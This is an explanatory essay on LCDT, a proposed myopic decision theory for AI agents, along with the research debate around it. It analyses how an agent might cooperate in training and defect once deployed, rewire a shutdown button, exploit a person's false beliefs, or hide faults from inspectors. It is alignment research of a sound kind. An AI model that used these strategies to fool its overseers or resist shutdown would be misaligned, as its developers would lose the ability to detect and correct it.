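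In the (1,1)-deception problem, the twin-self method gives a 5/8 probability of defecting. An agent with that policy puts probability 8/11 on being in training, which makes defecting and cooperating both worth 20/11. The other method, under which the agent revises its policy for all remaining steps, gives 3/4. Neither gives a probability of 1, because an agent that planned always to defect could never get past training and would infer that it was still there. It would then do better to cooperate once and let its later self collect 4. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) makes the same point about a driver who plans always to exit but, on reaching an intersection, would rather continue once and exit at the next. So in this case the wrong number doesn't affect Shimi and Hubinger's conclusion that CDT sometimes cooperates in order to defect later.

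### More steps

Their other remark about CDT does need correcting. They saw no reason to expect the probability of defecting to approach 1 except when M is much larger than N. In fact it falls. Let q = 1 − p be the probability of cooperating at each step. The agent defects in training with probability 1 − q^N and in deployment with probability q^N − q^(N+M), so the policy is worth

1 + 3q^N − 4q^(N+M)

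and the best q satisfies

q^M = 3N / (4(N + M))

| Training steps | Deployment steps | Best probability of defecting at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 32% |
| 1 | 10 | 24% |
| 1 | 100 | 5% |

An agent with a hundred later chances to defect loses little by cooperating almost every time. In the last row, it gets through training undetected 95% of the time. For any N and M, the best policy defects at most 62.5% of the time.

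CDT might not find the best policy, though. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a "CDT equilibrium" as a policy from which the agent can't gain by deviating once, if it expects to follow the policy everywhere else. With two or more training steps, always defecting is such an equilibrium. If the agent cooperates once, it arrives at another training step, where it defects and gets the same payoff of 1. The two options are therefore tied, and any chance, however small, that a later self cooperates is enough to make the agent cooperate too.

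Tewolde and colleagues study close relatives of the deception problem. In their "simulation problems", a tester runs the agent in simulations that the agent can't distinguish from reality, and deploys it only if it behaves well in all of them. In one example, a misaligned agent gets 10 for misbehaving once deployed, 1 for behaving, and 0 if the tester catches it. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5, and runs at most two. If the same odds apply before the second simulation as before the first, the best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 2.4. But always misbehaving is also an equilibrium, worth 2, and this time the agent strictly prefers it to behaving well. An agent that expects to misbehave gains more from the one-in-five chance of being deployed without any test than from the small chance of getting through two tests.

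A CDT agent can misbehave openly in some problems in this family. The policy it reaches may depend on the one it starts from. Tewolde's team found that ordinary optimisation methods, started from random policies, typically reached the best policy in the simulation problems that were small enough for an exact solver to finish.

### LCDT's answer

At a training step the agent's action goes to the overseer, who is an agent, so LCDT cuts the link and is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At a deployment step nobody is in the way and defecting pays 4. In the (1,1) case, an agent that puts probability t on being in training therefore values defecting above cooperating by

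(1 − t) × 4

It defects as long as it gives any chance at all to being in deployment.

Shimi and Hubinger stop there, but an agent that always defects never reaches deployment. If it knew this about itself, it would set t to 1 and become indifferent. Their verdict still holds, but only narrowly. An agent that sometimes cooperates will sometimes reach deployment, which gives it a reason to defect, so always defecting is the only policy it has no reason to abandon.

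One commenter suggested that an outside party could overturn this result by running 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and paying each of them r for cooperating. A simple program checks the action and makes the payment, so no agent lies between the two and LCDT has no link to cut. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the copies or the one deployed agent will cooperate once 1,000r is more than 4, so any payment above 0.004 per copy is enough. The commenter thought that better beliefs about such simulations might solve this, and that some kinds of trained model might already have them.

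### The results together

| Problem | Wanted | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a human | Likelier action | Likelier action | Likelier action |
| Imitate HCH | Likeliest answer | Likeliest answer | Likeliest answer |
| Approval computed directly | a | a | a |
| Approval given by a human | a | a | Indifferent |
| Self-modification, with imitation or approval | Leave itself alone | No gain from modifying | Indifferent, so presumably leaves itself alone |
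| Self-modification, with HCH | Leave itself and the model alone | Alters the model | Indifferent, so presumably leaves both alone |
| Iterated imitation | Match in every early round | Fails on purpose | Matches |
| (1,1)-deception | Always defect | Defects with probability 5/8 | Always defects |

Holtman noticed that few of these problems resemble the usual test for machine-learning agents, a long series of decisions in which the agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time. He expected LCDT to do very well in such a test if a sensor supplied the reward, and to be useless if a person did.

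### Variants that did worse

Shimi and Hubinger originally planned to propose a collection of short-sighted decision theories. LCDT turned out much better than the others, which they listed in a "cemetery".

LCDT[N] was an attempt to find a middle ground between LCDT and CDT. Here N is the number of other decisions through which the agent traces its influence before it starts cutting links. LCDT[0] is plain LCDT, and the rule approaches CDT as N grows. This would be useful if some intermediate N kept most of LCDT's safety and more of CDT's ability, but the safety is already lost at N = 1. In iterated imitation, every choice the agent makes has a direct arrow to the human's final decision. LCDT[1] leaves those arrows in place, so it deliberately fails the early rounds. In the deception problem, it keeps the link to the overseer, so it no longer always defects.

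Shimi and Hubinger also report that LCDT[1] self-modifies in every problem that allows it except plain imitation. This is easy to see for HCH, where the simulated humans are only one step away from the decision to self-modify, but harder for approval, where the argument that CDT would not modify itself seems to apply equally well to LCDT.

Symmetric CDT also cuts the links between other people, treating them as lonely too. This makes the agent model HCH wrongly, because HCH works only because the humans in it answer each other's questions. Suppose the human at the top passes on whatever a copy says, and the copy is certain to say b after consulting a further copy. With those links cut, the agent must take each human's answer from a prior. If the prior is even, the agent gives b a probability of one half, although the true probability is 1.

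The remaining two variants assume the worst about other people. Nash LCDT makes the same cuts as LCDT, but instead of averaging over a self-prior, it assumes that downstream agents will do whatever gives it the least utility. In a matching game, people who can't see the agent's move do the most damage by choosing at random. Every action then has the same chance of a match, so the agent is indifferent. Shimi and Hubinger find this indifference in the HCH problem with self-modification and in both approval problems with a human, and say it isn't clear what the agent would decide.

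Nash CDT keeps the links to other agents, so the imagined opponents can wait for the agent's move and then respond to it. In a matching game where the human moves second, the imagined human would mismatch every time, so every action would be worth 0. Shimi and Hubinger thought this rule had all the problems of Nash LCDT and possibly more. They also doubted that agents this suspicious would get much done, because paranoid people are rarely very productive.

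## Imitating an amplified human without deception

An agent that ignores its influence on other agents won't, for example, ask anyone to open a door, so it has few obvious uses. The main one Shimi and Hubinger had in mind was imitating HCH.

### A question split among copies

HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". The name is recursive, like the process it describes. Christiano proposed HCH to describe what a person would conclude with vastly more time and help.

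Suppose an engineer, Alice, has one hour to advise her town whether to repair or replace a bridge. An hour isn't enough, but she can give three smaller questions (what would each option cost, how long would a repaired bridge last, how much traffic will the bridge carry in thirty years) to three copies of herself. Each copy also has an hour and can pass three questions of its own to further copies. The copy working on the bridge's lifetime might ask another how fast the steel is rusting. Each copy returns its answer to whoever asked, and Alice combines the three she receives.

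Nobody in the tree works for more than an hour. But with ten levels of copies below Alice, it contains

(3¹¹ − 1) / 2 = 88,573

people, so her answer draws on about 44 working years. If each person asks ten questions instead of three, it draws on more than 11 billion hours. The ideal version has no limit on depth at all.

Imitative amplification is a way to train a system towards this ideal. The trainers first train a model to imitate Alice working alone. Alice then answers harder questions with the model standing in for her copies, and the trainers train the model to imitate this assisted Alice. They repeat this step with the improved model as her helper. Each round trains the model to imitate roughly one more level of the tree. With perfect imitation, infinitely many rounds would give HCH.

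Imitation won't be perfect, and Holtman warned in the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that the recursion might amplify the flaws. If each person in the tree goes wrong 1% of the time and any mistake ruins the final answer, a tree with three levels below Alice (40 people) gives the right answer 67% of the time. With five levels (364 people), the answer is right less than 3% of the time. In practice, a mistake is less likely to ruin the answer, since Alice can ask for the same thing in two ways and compare. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought the problem might be manageable if the learned model of Alice wasn't overconfident about its own accuracy. Answers would then become more uncertain as they came back up the tree, which is less harmful than becoming more wrong.

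### Why an imitator might interfere with its target

Hubinger gave his fullest argument for this use of LCDT in November 2021, in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, which he posted under the name evhub, and in the long discussion below it. ("Prosaic" alignment means alignment using roughly the machine learning methods that already exist.)

He starts from the claim that a real amplified human, built from someone trustworthy, would very likely be safe and more capable than any single person. Nobody can run one because it is far too inefficient, so the developers need a more efficient system for finding HCH's answer.

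Training a model on examples of Alice's answers doesn't reliably produce such a system, because the model may end up with a different goal, as the robot on the grid did. Hubinger thought a model with no guarantee beyond similar behaviour would be unsafe to amplify, and probably unsafe even to train. He wanted a model whose actual goal is to match HCH.

Even that goal is dangerous in most kinds of optimiser, because pursuing it well gives them reasons to do other things. An imitator might seize more computers in order to simulate HCH better. It might also make its target easier to predict. Suppose the agent gets 1 for each answer that matches HCH's, and faces one question today and another tomorrow. Its best answer today has a 90% chance of matching. A stranger answer has only a 70% chance, but would confuse the people using the system so much that tomorrow they'd ask something trivial, which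 the agent would certainly match. Otherwise they will ask something hard, and it will match 70% of the time. A CDT agent compares

0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6

0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7

and gives the strange answer. It doesn't care about confusing people, but it gets a better score that way.

Hubinger's first remedy is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own actions instead of the state of the world. This requires a "Cartesian boundary", a line around the agent that observations cross going in and actions cross going out. The boundary is robust if the agent would draw it in the same place whatever else it learned. Yudkowsky asked why a boundary would stop an agent from wanting more computers. Hubinger replied that a goal about actions does this, not the boundary by itself, and cited Alex Turner's proof that the usual pressure to acquire resources disappears for such goals. In the bridge example, HCH would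 respond to the question with advice about the bridge, so an imitator that responds by breaking into a data centre has already failed to match HCH.

That leaves two problems. The agent might cooperate with its copies or with its past and future selves because they think alike. A suitable form of CDT prevents this. It might also alter other agents, or build new ones that lack its restrictions, and Hubinger relies on LCDT's cuts to prevent that. In the two-day example, tomorrow's score depends on the people's next question and the agent's own later answer, so an LCDT agent treats that score as fixed and gives the honest answer today. Without going through another agent, it can affect only the part of its score that measures the gap between its own next output and HCH's. It can't gain by moving HCH closer, so it moves its own output towards HCH's.

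### Whose goals the reasoning serves

If HCH plans for the next thirty years, an imitator has to think about the next thirty years too. One commenter found it odd to call such a system myopic. Shimi replied that the imitator and HCH have different aims. The imitator may work through long-term consequences in great detail, but only to find out what HCH would do next.

A chess program that imitates a particular grandmaster has to look many moves ahead, because the grandmaster does, but it doesn't necessarily have the goal of winning. In a position where the grandmaster would probably blunder, the imitator blunders too, while a program that had acquired the grandmaster's goal would play the better move.

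This separation protects people only from deception that the simulator itself introduces. If HCH would give a deceptive answer, a faithful imitator would give it too. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be honest. He argued that even if HCH were deceptive, the simulator would have no incentive to hide its own workings, so inspecting it would be difficult but not adversarial, which he called a very small comfort.

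Shimi and Hubinger also expected an LCDT agent's computation to be easier to understand than that of a model that merely acts like HCH, because the agent needs an explicit causal model of its target. A commenter pointed out that this causal model might consist of three nodes, with data going into a box marked "HCH" and an answer coming out. The box could be as opaque as any neural network. LCDT itself doesn't require a more detailed breakdown, but Shimi expected a competitive agent to need one, and thought it would help to know which part of the model represents the human.

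### Faults that show in training

LCDT doesn't prevent HCH from giving bad advice, or an agent from ending up with a goal other than imitating HCH. Collman suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its later selves will act the same way whatever it does now. Hubinger accepted this, but said the point of LCDT is that an agent misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training. An agent that deletes itself will do so in training, where the developers can see and correct the behavior.

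Ordinary testing works quite well when an agent isn't trying to hide its faults. If an agent misbehaves on 1% of tasks, 300 randomly chosen tests will reveal this 95% of the time. A deceptive agent that recognises tests will pass them all, however many there are. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, summed up the intuition in a comment on Hubinger's post, saying that an agent's bad goal is much less likely to go unnoticed by luck than because the agent is trying to hide it.

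An agent with a rare fault can still pass its tests by luck. If it misbehaves on one task in a million, it has a 99.97% chance of passing 300 tests. Hubinger claimed only that good behaviour in training would carry over to similar situations.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that, in simulated cyberattack tests at the UK AI Security Institute, newer Anthropic models more often reason that they may be in a test, and that this generally leads them not to attack. An LCDT agent that recognised a test would have no reason to behave well to impress the testers, but it might have no reason to misbehave either. Suppose it wants money in a real bank account, and the test uses a fake bank. Stealing gains it nothing in the test and something in deployment, so it steals only in deployment, without planning to mislead anyone. The (1,1)-deception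 problem has the same weakness. If the agent can tell the two steps apart, it is indifferent in training and defects in deployment. So Hubinger's "if and only if" requires more than LCDT. Either the misbehaviour also has to benefit the agent in training, by a route that doesn't go through the overseer, or the agent has to be unsure whether it is in training or deployment.

LCDT also doesn't give developers a way to correct the fault. Shimi called this a crucial detail of aligning an AI and said he didn't know how to solve it.

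### The November 2021 dispute

In Hubinger's post, LCDT supports the first of eight steps, which is to find a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything people want from a powerful AI but never have a reason to deceive. Later steps would get a model into that class and keep it there. Hubinger expected the first step to be one of the easiest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought it contained the whole difficulty. He compared it to the fable in which mice plan to put a bell on the cat, and the other steps to discussing all the good things to do once the cat is wearing it.

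Yudkowsky asked what the AI was supposed to accomplish. He had in mind a "pivotal act", one big enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI, and his example was designing molecular-scale machines. Such a design has to work in the physical world for hours or days after the AI produces it, so something has to choose it for those later effects. Yudkowsky didn't think it mattered whether the parts doing the choosing were individually short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that a single transistor can't plan.

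The commenter TekhneMakre compared this to a conservation law. If an AI's plans reliably have specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences, the AI must have reasoned about far-reaching consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed this version. Turner later illustrated it with a trip to a shop when one of two roads may be closed. A plan that always gets you there has to respond differently depending on which road is closed. An ambitious plan has to cope with many possible obstacles, including people who try to stop it.

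Hubinger agreed with the law, but said it was irrelevant to what he meant by myopia. An imitator of HCH would use deduction, prediction and search to reason about distant effects like any other optimiser, and would use all of that reasoning to choose its next output. He called the agent myopic in the only sense he cared about, which was that it has no reason to deceive.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, split the disagreement into two claims, that a pivotal act inherently involves long time horizons and that a myopic system can't solve a problem with long time horizons. Hubinger accepted the first and rejected the second. Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky would then say the far-sightedness had only moved into HCH, which would be either dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough. Replacing HCH with something both capable and aligned might be about as hard as the whole alignment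 problem.

dxu, another commenter, developed this into a dilemma, speaking mostly for how he understood Yudkowsky's position. If an imitator leaves out the part of the target that does the useful work, it isn't useful. If it captures that part, it also captures whatever made the target dangerous. Adding a layer of imitation, on this view, is like adding gears to a perpetual motion machine, which makes the impossible part harder to find but doesn't remove it. Hubinger answered that an imitator of something deceptive will obviously deceive, so developers shouldn't choose a deceptive target. They need the imitator only because a safe target like HCH is too inefficient to run.

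dxu replied that this takes for granted a process that is both powerful and honest. Deception is one of many strategies that a capable planner finds useful, and a filter that kept the good strategies and removed the bad ones would have to contain most of what people value. LCDT is no such filter for the target, since its cuts apply only to the imitator's own choices. The case for HCH's honesty therefore rests on Alice being honest and on the tree preserving her honesty across tens of thousands of separate hours of work. Hubinger didn't argue for that in any detail.

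He did concede that HCH probably isn't capable enough for a pivotal act. To go further, he suggested giving the same kind of agent a more powerful goal. In "imitative generalisation", for example, the agent would look for the hypothesis h with the largest value of

P_HCH(h) × P(data | h)

The first factor is how plausible HCH finds the hypothesis before seeing the data, and the second is how well the hypothesis predicts the data. The agent could then find patterns that HCH would never have spotted, and HCH would judge only whether they make sense. Whether LCDT can pursue this goal depends on how one draws the causal graph. If HCH has rated every hypothesis in advance, there is no link from the agent's decision to HCH's ratings for LCDT to cut. If HCH rates only the hypothesis the agent proposes, that rating is a decision downstream of the agent, and an LCDT agent is indifferent, as in the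 approval problem with a human.

Yudkowsky's other main objection was that the first copies would be imperfect. Edouard Harris, trying to restate Hubinger's view, imagined a clever and trustworthy man called Bob. If people could run Bob's brain as software at a million times normal speed, he could do a million years of thinking in a year. They can't copy his brain, so they train a model on what he does and speed that up. Harris thought the scheme depended on finding a Bob whom people could trust that much. Yudkowsky thought it would fail before that mattered, because imperfect imitations of Bob would arrive long before faithful ones. He thought that if people used the imperfect ones for vast amounts of work, the imitations would kill everyone.

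Hubinger agreed that this was a good objection to plain imitative amplification, but said it didn't apply to his own proposal because he wanted a model that is really trying to match an amplified Bob, not one that has merely learned to resemble Bob. This answers the worry about hidden goals but doesn't fully answer the one about errors, since an agent can sincerely try to match HCH and still get it wrong, and LCDT does nothing to make the agent's predictions more accurate. Wentworth made the related point that an AI that imitates human alignment researchers should be about as safe as they are, but only if it imitates them correctly and has them do the kind of work they'd really do. HCH doesn't meet the second condition, because people don't normally do research in isolated hours, and Wentworth expected it to work much less well than ordinary research.

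### Whether training would produce such an agent

TekhneMakre objected that the agent Hubinger described is very unnatural. TekhneMakre argued that a model must understand distant consequences to imitate a far-sighted person, that by default it will come to care about some of them, and that it will then almost certainly deceive. Hubinger agreed that a trained model would pick up goals of its own by default, but said this wasn't inevitable. At this stage he was only asking what a non-deceptive agent could look like. He challenged TekhneMakre to explain how an agent whose goal was to imitate him, and which used something like LCDT, would deceive anyone if he never would.

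TekhneMakre granted that a model imitating an amplified human plausibly wouldn't deceive, on three conditions. The model must really be trying only to imitate, it must be competent enough not to acquire other aims by accident, and training must not lead it to scheme. Hubinger said that LCDT met the first two conditions and that the third was "where all the action is".

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked why it should be easier to give a model the goal of imitating HCH than the goal of doing what people want. A model that constantly plans like HCH might simply adopt HCH's long-term goals, which seemed to Ngo more natural to learn than the idea of imitation. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably produce a model with the wrong goal. He planned to use tools that look inside a model to check whether it belongs to the safe class. Developers would get the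 model into that class before it was capable of deception, then check that each further step of training kept it there.

For this to work, the class has to be easy enough to specify. Hubinger thought neural network training favours simple solutions, provided they don't take too long to run. If each extra bit needed to describe a design halves its chances, then a design that needs 20 extra bits is about a million times less likely. He replied to Ngo that LCDT at least puts a ceiling on the cost of myopia. Writing K for the number of bits needed to specify something, the claim is roughly

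K(LCDT) ≤ K(CDT) + K(agent) + a small constant

because once a system has the concept of an agent, the instruction to cut the links is short. Nobody had a comparable bound for "obey humans". Hubinger added that people already know how to build myopic optimisers if they don't mind weak ones, but can't build one that obeys humans at any level of ability.

The capability ceiling may still be high. If a model already has a clear concept of an agent, pointing to it takes little extra work, and *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests that large language models might have one because people write so much about agents. If the model lacks one, the work required could be prohibitive. For this reason, Hubinger considered LCDT less natural than he would like and didn't expect the final solution to look much like it. He used it as a proof of concept, to show that an optimiser that really only imitates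 HCH is possible.

Hubinger expected other companies to copy the leading one, as they had with large language models. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, replied that companies copied language models because those gave the best results, and he doubted that many would follow a leader whose myopic systems performed worse. Hubinger answered that for any real use, "best results" includes alignment.

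### Agents inside the simulation

Collman raised the more basic question of whether an LCDT agent could compute the imitation at all, first with Hubinger in August 2021 and again in November.

HCH consists of agents. If HCH itself counts as an agent because of how it behaves, then a simulation that gives the same answer as HCH to every question should count as one too. Building the simulation out of small parts that aren't individually agents doesn't avoid this, because a person is also built out of such parts. A rule that let the agent treat the simulation as a collection of parts would also let it manipulate real people by treating them as collections of cells.

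If the simulation contains agents, an LCDT agent will misjudge its influence on them. Suppose the system answers the bridge question by running a simulated Alice, which it labels as an agent. It can give her either a summary of the engineering survey or the full text. Its final answer matches HCH's 60% of the time with the summary and 90% of the time with the full text, but the full text uses computing time worth 0.05. A CDT agent values the full text at 0.85 and the summary at 0.60, so it provides the full text. An LCDT agent cuts the link between what it gives the simulated Alice and how she responds, which is the same cut that stops it from tampering with HCH. With a self-prior of one half on each option, it expects a match 75% of the time either way. It therefore values the full text at 0.70 and the summary at 0.75, and provides the summary, which makes its answer less likely to match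 HCH's.

Hubinger initially replied that LCDT doesn't prevent an agent from affecting things downstream of other agents, so the system can still adjust its final answer. Collman accepted that but pointed out that the system also needs to make good choices about the simulation itself. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern, but said it comes only from running agents internally, not from having the goal of imitating one. LCDT would push the system to predict HCH without creating any agents, which he thought might even be an advantage because such a method seems safer. He admitted that doing this efficiently might be impossible.

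He also saw the difficulty as part of a wider problem for every theory based on CDT, which is how to determine when a system should treat its own internal computation as one decision and when it should break it into pieces. He hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for working out which variables come before which, would help.

Collman doubted that this would be enough, because an LCDT system won't aim to create an agent but may still create one by accident. For example, it may modify a piece of software to make it more useful and in doing so turn it into an agent. It can't guard against this by planning ahead, since it ignores any effect it would have on that agent's decisions. In Collman's view, a system can't reliably avoid creating something if it is completely indifferent to its influence on that thing.

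He tentatively suggested a weaker rule, LCDTn. (This is unrelated to LCDT[N], which counts the decisions along a path.) Each agent gets a number, n, and cuts its links to every other agent except LCDT agents with a higher number. An agent numbered 1 can therefore build a helper numbered 2 and reason properly about what the helper will do, and the helper can use a third. Every agent still cuts its links to people and to its own later decisions, because those decisions have the same number as the present one.

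LCDTn would let a system divide its work among helpers that are themselves restricted. An agent could also make long plans through a chain of helpers with rising numbers, though it still couldn't plan to win over an overseer. But LCDTn doesn't solve the case that started the discussion, because the humans inside HCH reason as humans do. A faithful simulation of Alice isn't an LCDT agent with any number, so the system would still cut its links to her. Collman thought the idea probably didn't work, and noted that it doesn't address agents that appear by accident.

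### Where the model of HCH comes from

In the HCH test problem, the agent starts with a good model of HCH. Nearly all of the agent's ability comes from that model. Much of the risk does too, because LCDT wasn't used to build the model.

An LCDT agent would also have little reason to build one. Suppose an hour of reading about steel lowers its utility by 0.1 today and raises its chance of matching HCH on tomorrow's question from 0.6 to 0.9. If a match is worth 1, a CDT agent gains 0.2 overall and does the reading. An LCDT agent counts only the loss, because the benefit depends on its own decision tomorrow, which it assumes it can't influence today. Writing notes doesn't help, because the agent also ignores their effect on that decision.

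Shimi and Hubinger's design avoids this because learning happens outside the agent's decisions. But LCDT's guarantees then don't cover the training process, and a learned model of HCH could contain a planner with its own goals.

Training might also work against the cuts. In the door example, asking gets better results than walking round, so training that rewards the agent for its results favours any change that makes it ask. One such change is for its world model to stop labelling the person as an agent. The decision rule depends on such labels, and they could disappear while the rule itself stayed the same. Training the agent only to imitate reduces this pressure but may not remove it, since a system that handles its simulated Alice well will imitate HCH better than one that doesn't.

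Hubinger's plan relies on checking the model during training, possibly by having the model use the checking tools on its own successor. Anthony DiGiovanni asked how this could work, since the tools are supposed to be reliable only on models that aren't deceptive, and the successor will at some point be capable of deception. The developers would then need some other guarantee of the successor's honesty before they could use the tools to confirm its myopia, and if they had that guarantee, it isn't clear why they would need myopia.

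### Training and a model's decision theory

Nobody appears to have built or trained an LCDT agent in the five years since the proposal. The recommender that Farquhar and colleagues tested ignored its effects on users' tastes, but it didn't imitate anyone or make long plans.

There is some newer evidence on whether training can change which decision theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The experimenters had the model play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, using 32 different stories. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. The payoffs to the player were:

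| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

For each story, the experimenters sampled 16 responses and scored each one by its average payoff against the other 15. They then reinforced responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If k of the 16 responses cooperate, then

score for cooperating = (2k − 17) / 15

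score for defecting = 2k / 15

Defecting always scores higher by 17/15, so training pushes the model towards defection and reinforces the reasoning that led to it, which is often CDT's argument about the twins.

After 70 steps of this, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from supporting only evidential decision theory to supporting only CDT, and 2 moved the other way. In 20 attempts before training, the model never called it irrational to cooperate with a twin, but afterwards it called it irrational in 18 of 20. When asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, though, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. The change in its views evidently depended a good deal on the wording of the question.

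The experimenters chose a simple setting that would make the effect easy to produce. They expect the push towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in realistic training, and think that developers might easily override it. The experiment suggests that a model's decision theory isn't fixed and can shift as an unintended side effect of rewards. A developer might use that to train a model towards a chosen rule, such as LCDT, but later training for some other purpose could shift it again. The training also moved the model only as far as CDT. An LCDT agent has to ignore real causal links, and rewards for getting things done with other people's help would teach it to take those links into account.

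## Forms of deception the cuts leave open

Hubinger wrote in the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that the point of LCDT was to produce "an agent that's never deceptive", even if it wasn't aligned. If the right nodes are labelled, the cuts remove an agent's usual reason to behave well until oversight ends and then stop. But an agent can mislead or outmanoeuvre people in other ways. To check a particular case, one can follow the arrows from the agent's action to its payoff and see whether they pass through a labelled decision.

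### Rewired buttons

Collman imagined a person about to press one of two buttons, A or B. An LCDT agent can't aim to change which button the person presses, but it can swap the wires so that A does what B used to do.

The agent's action changes the wiring, and the wiring affects what happens when someone presses a button. The person's decision also affects the result, but it isn't on the path that runs from the agent's action through the wiring to the result. If the person can't see the wiring, there is no link from the agent's action to their decision for LCDT to cut.

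Suppose button A shuts a machine down, button B keeps it running, and the person will press A with probability 0.9. The agent can swap the buttons' wires, and it gets 1 if the machine keeps running. Leaving the wires alone is worth 0.1 and swapping them is worth 0.9, so an LCDT agent swaps them, just as a CDT agent would. Collman pointed out that this trick is very general. The agent can predict what a person will do, then put something between the action and its result so that the action produces whatever the agent wants.

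Shimi admitted that he hadn't thought of this, and his first reaction was that it counts as open misbehaviour and not deception, because the agent would let any overseer see what it had done. Suppose the agent can swap the wires either in plain view or behind a panel. A person who sees the swap will press B instead with probability 0.9, so the machine will probably stop. A CDT agent therefore values the open swap at 0.1 and the hidden one at 0.9, and would give up as much as 0.8 in value to use the panel. An LCDT agent cuts the link between what the person sees and what the person presses, so it gives both swaps the same value and won't give up any value to hide the swap.

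Collman replied that the agent won't make any effort to be seen either, so it will work behind the panel if that is slightly easier. Shimi agreed. Collman thought this was probably acceptable because active deception was the main worry.

He was more concerned about what happens when developers correct the faults they find. Suppose an agent has learned 100 such tricks, of which 90 are visible to the developers and 10 happen to be hidden. If the developers train away the 90 they see, only hidden tricks remain, even though the agent never tried to hide anything.

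Unlike a schemer, an LCDT agent has no reason to move its tricks elsewhere when an inspector starts looking behind panels. Inspecting new places at random should therefore keep turning up faults, though it won't help with tricks that inspectors wouldn't recognise even if they saw them.

According to Collman, the agent would have to ignore its influence on what other people's decisions lead to, as well as on the decisions themselves. But a rule that forbade the rewiring on that basis would also forbid the agent from imitating HCH, because the graphs of the two problems have the same shape. In the imitation problem, the agent's answer and HCH's answer both affect whether the two match, just as the wiring and the button press both affect what the machine does.

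### The goalkeeper

Holtman's example of a robot shooting at goal raises a different possibility, that an agent might exploit what an opponent already expects. The robot is better at kicking left. With some invented numbers, its chances of scoring might be:

| | Keeper goes left | Keeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot kicks left | 50% | 90% |
| Robot kicks right | 90% | 30% |

Holtman reasoned that the keeper would naturally expect this robot to kick left and would lean that way, so the robot would do better by kicking right. If the keeper goes left 80% of the time, kicking right scores 78% of the time and kicking left only 58%. He called this a form of deception that LCDT was meant to prevent.

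He later accepted that LCDT has nothing to cut here, because the keeper commits before seeing the kick. The commenter who pointed this out also doubted that the kick was deceptive, since it shows exactly what the robot wants. Collman added that the robot should still kick left most of the time if both sides play well. With the numbers above, a good keeper goes left 60% of the time, and the robot then scores 66% of the time with either kick. A surprise kick to the right does better only if the keeper goes left more often than that.

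The cuts start to matter if there is a second penalty and the keeper remembers the first. Suppose the keeper is equally likely to go either way at first, so that kicking left scores 70% of the time and kicking right 60%. After a kick to the left, the keeper goes left 70% of the time at the next penalty. After a kick to the right, the keeper goes left only 10% of the time. If the robot makes the better kick at the second penalty, its expected goals are

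left first, then right: 0.70 + 0.72 = 1.42

right first, then left: 0.60 + 0.86 = 1.46

A CDT robot kicks right first, to mislead the keeper about its second kick. An LCDT robot ignores how its first kick affects the keeper and its own next kick, so it kicks left. At the second penalty it finds the keeper leaning left, and kicks right. It exploits an expectation that it created, but it didn't create the expectation for that purpose.

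Holtman said he mostly associated the word "deception" with multi-step plans that first give someone a false belief and then exploit it. LCDT removes the agent's reason to take the first step, but doesn't stop it from exploiting a false belief that someone already has, whatever its source.

Even in this repeated game, the self-prior doesn't change what the robot does. The first kick affects the second penalty only through the keeper's decision and the robot's own, and LCDT cuts both links. The self-prior would matter only if the kick also changed the second penalty physically, for example by tearing up the turf so that the next kick to the left is less accurate. How much the damage reduces the robot's chance of scoring depends on where the keeper dives and where the robot kicks next time, and the robot would use its self-prior to estimate both.

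Holtman suggested a safer rule, under which the robot assumes the keeper expects it to kick at random. If this makes the imagined keeper equally likely to go either way, the robot always kicks left, its stronger side, and expects no benefit from surprising the keeper. But a keeper who knows the rule can always go left too, which cuts the robot's scoring rate to 50%.

### People without labels

In the two-penalty game, LCDT only removes the plan to set up the keeper because the robot's model labels the keeper as an agent. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledged that "all its guarantees disappear" if the labels are missing. Their example is a model that describes a person as a set of gears, none of which is an agent by itself.

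In a detailed enough model of the person who might open the door, the agent's request moves the air, the air moves an eardrum, nerve cells fire, muscles contract and the handle turns. No node in this chain stands for the person's decision, so LCDT has no link to cut. The agent values asking at 9, as a CDT agent does. If lying opened the door, the agent would value lying in the same way.

One missing label can be enough to bring back the deceptive plan in iterated imitation. Suppose there are five rounds, the last match is worth 10, and the model labels the agent's own later decisions but not the human's. Failing the first round on purpose costs 1. It raises the chance of a match in the last round from one half to certainty, but only if the agent also fails the other three early rounds. Let f be the probability the agent assigns to that. Failing then pays when

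5f > 1

If the agent expects to fail each of those rounds with probability 0.6, f is about 0.22 and it fails on purpose, but if it expects to fail each with probability 0.5, f is about 0.13 and it matches. With the label in place, it matches regardless of how likely it thinks it is to fail.

Very coarse models can also lack decision labels. In the recommender example from Everitt and colleagues, the user's opinions are an ordinary node. An LCDT recommender using this graph would have nothing to cut, and would polarise people to get 6.8 expected clicks, as the CDT recommender did. An opinion isn't obviously a decision, so even a careful modeller might leave it unlabelled. The same is true of nodes such as "demand" or "public mood", which each sum up the choices of thousands of people.

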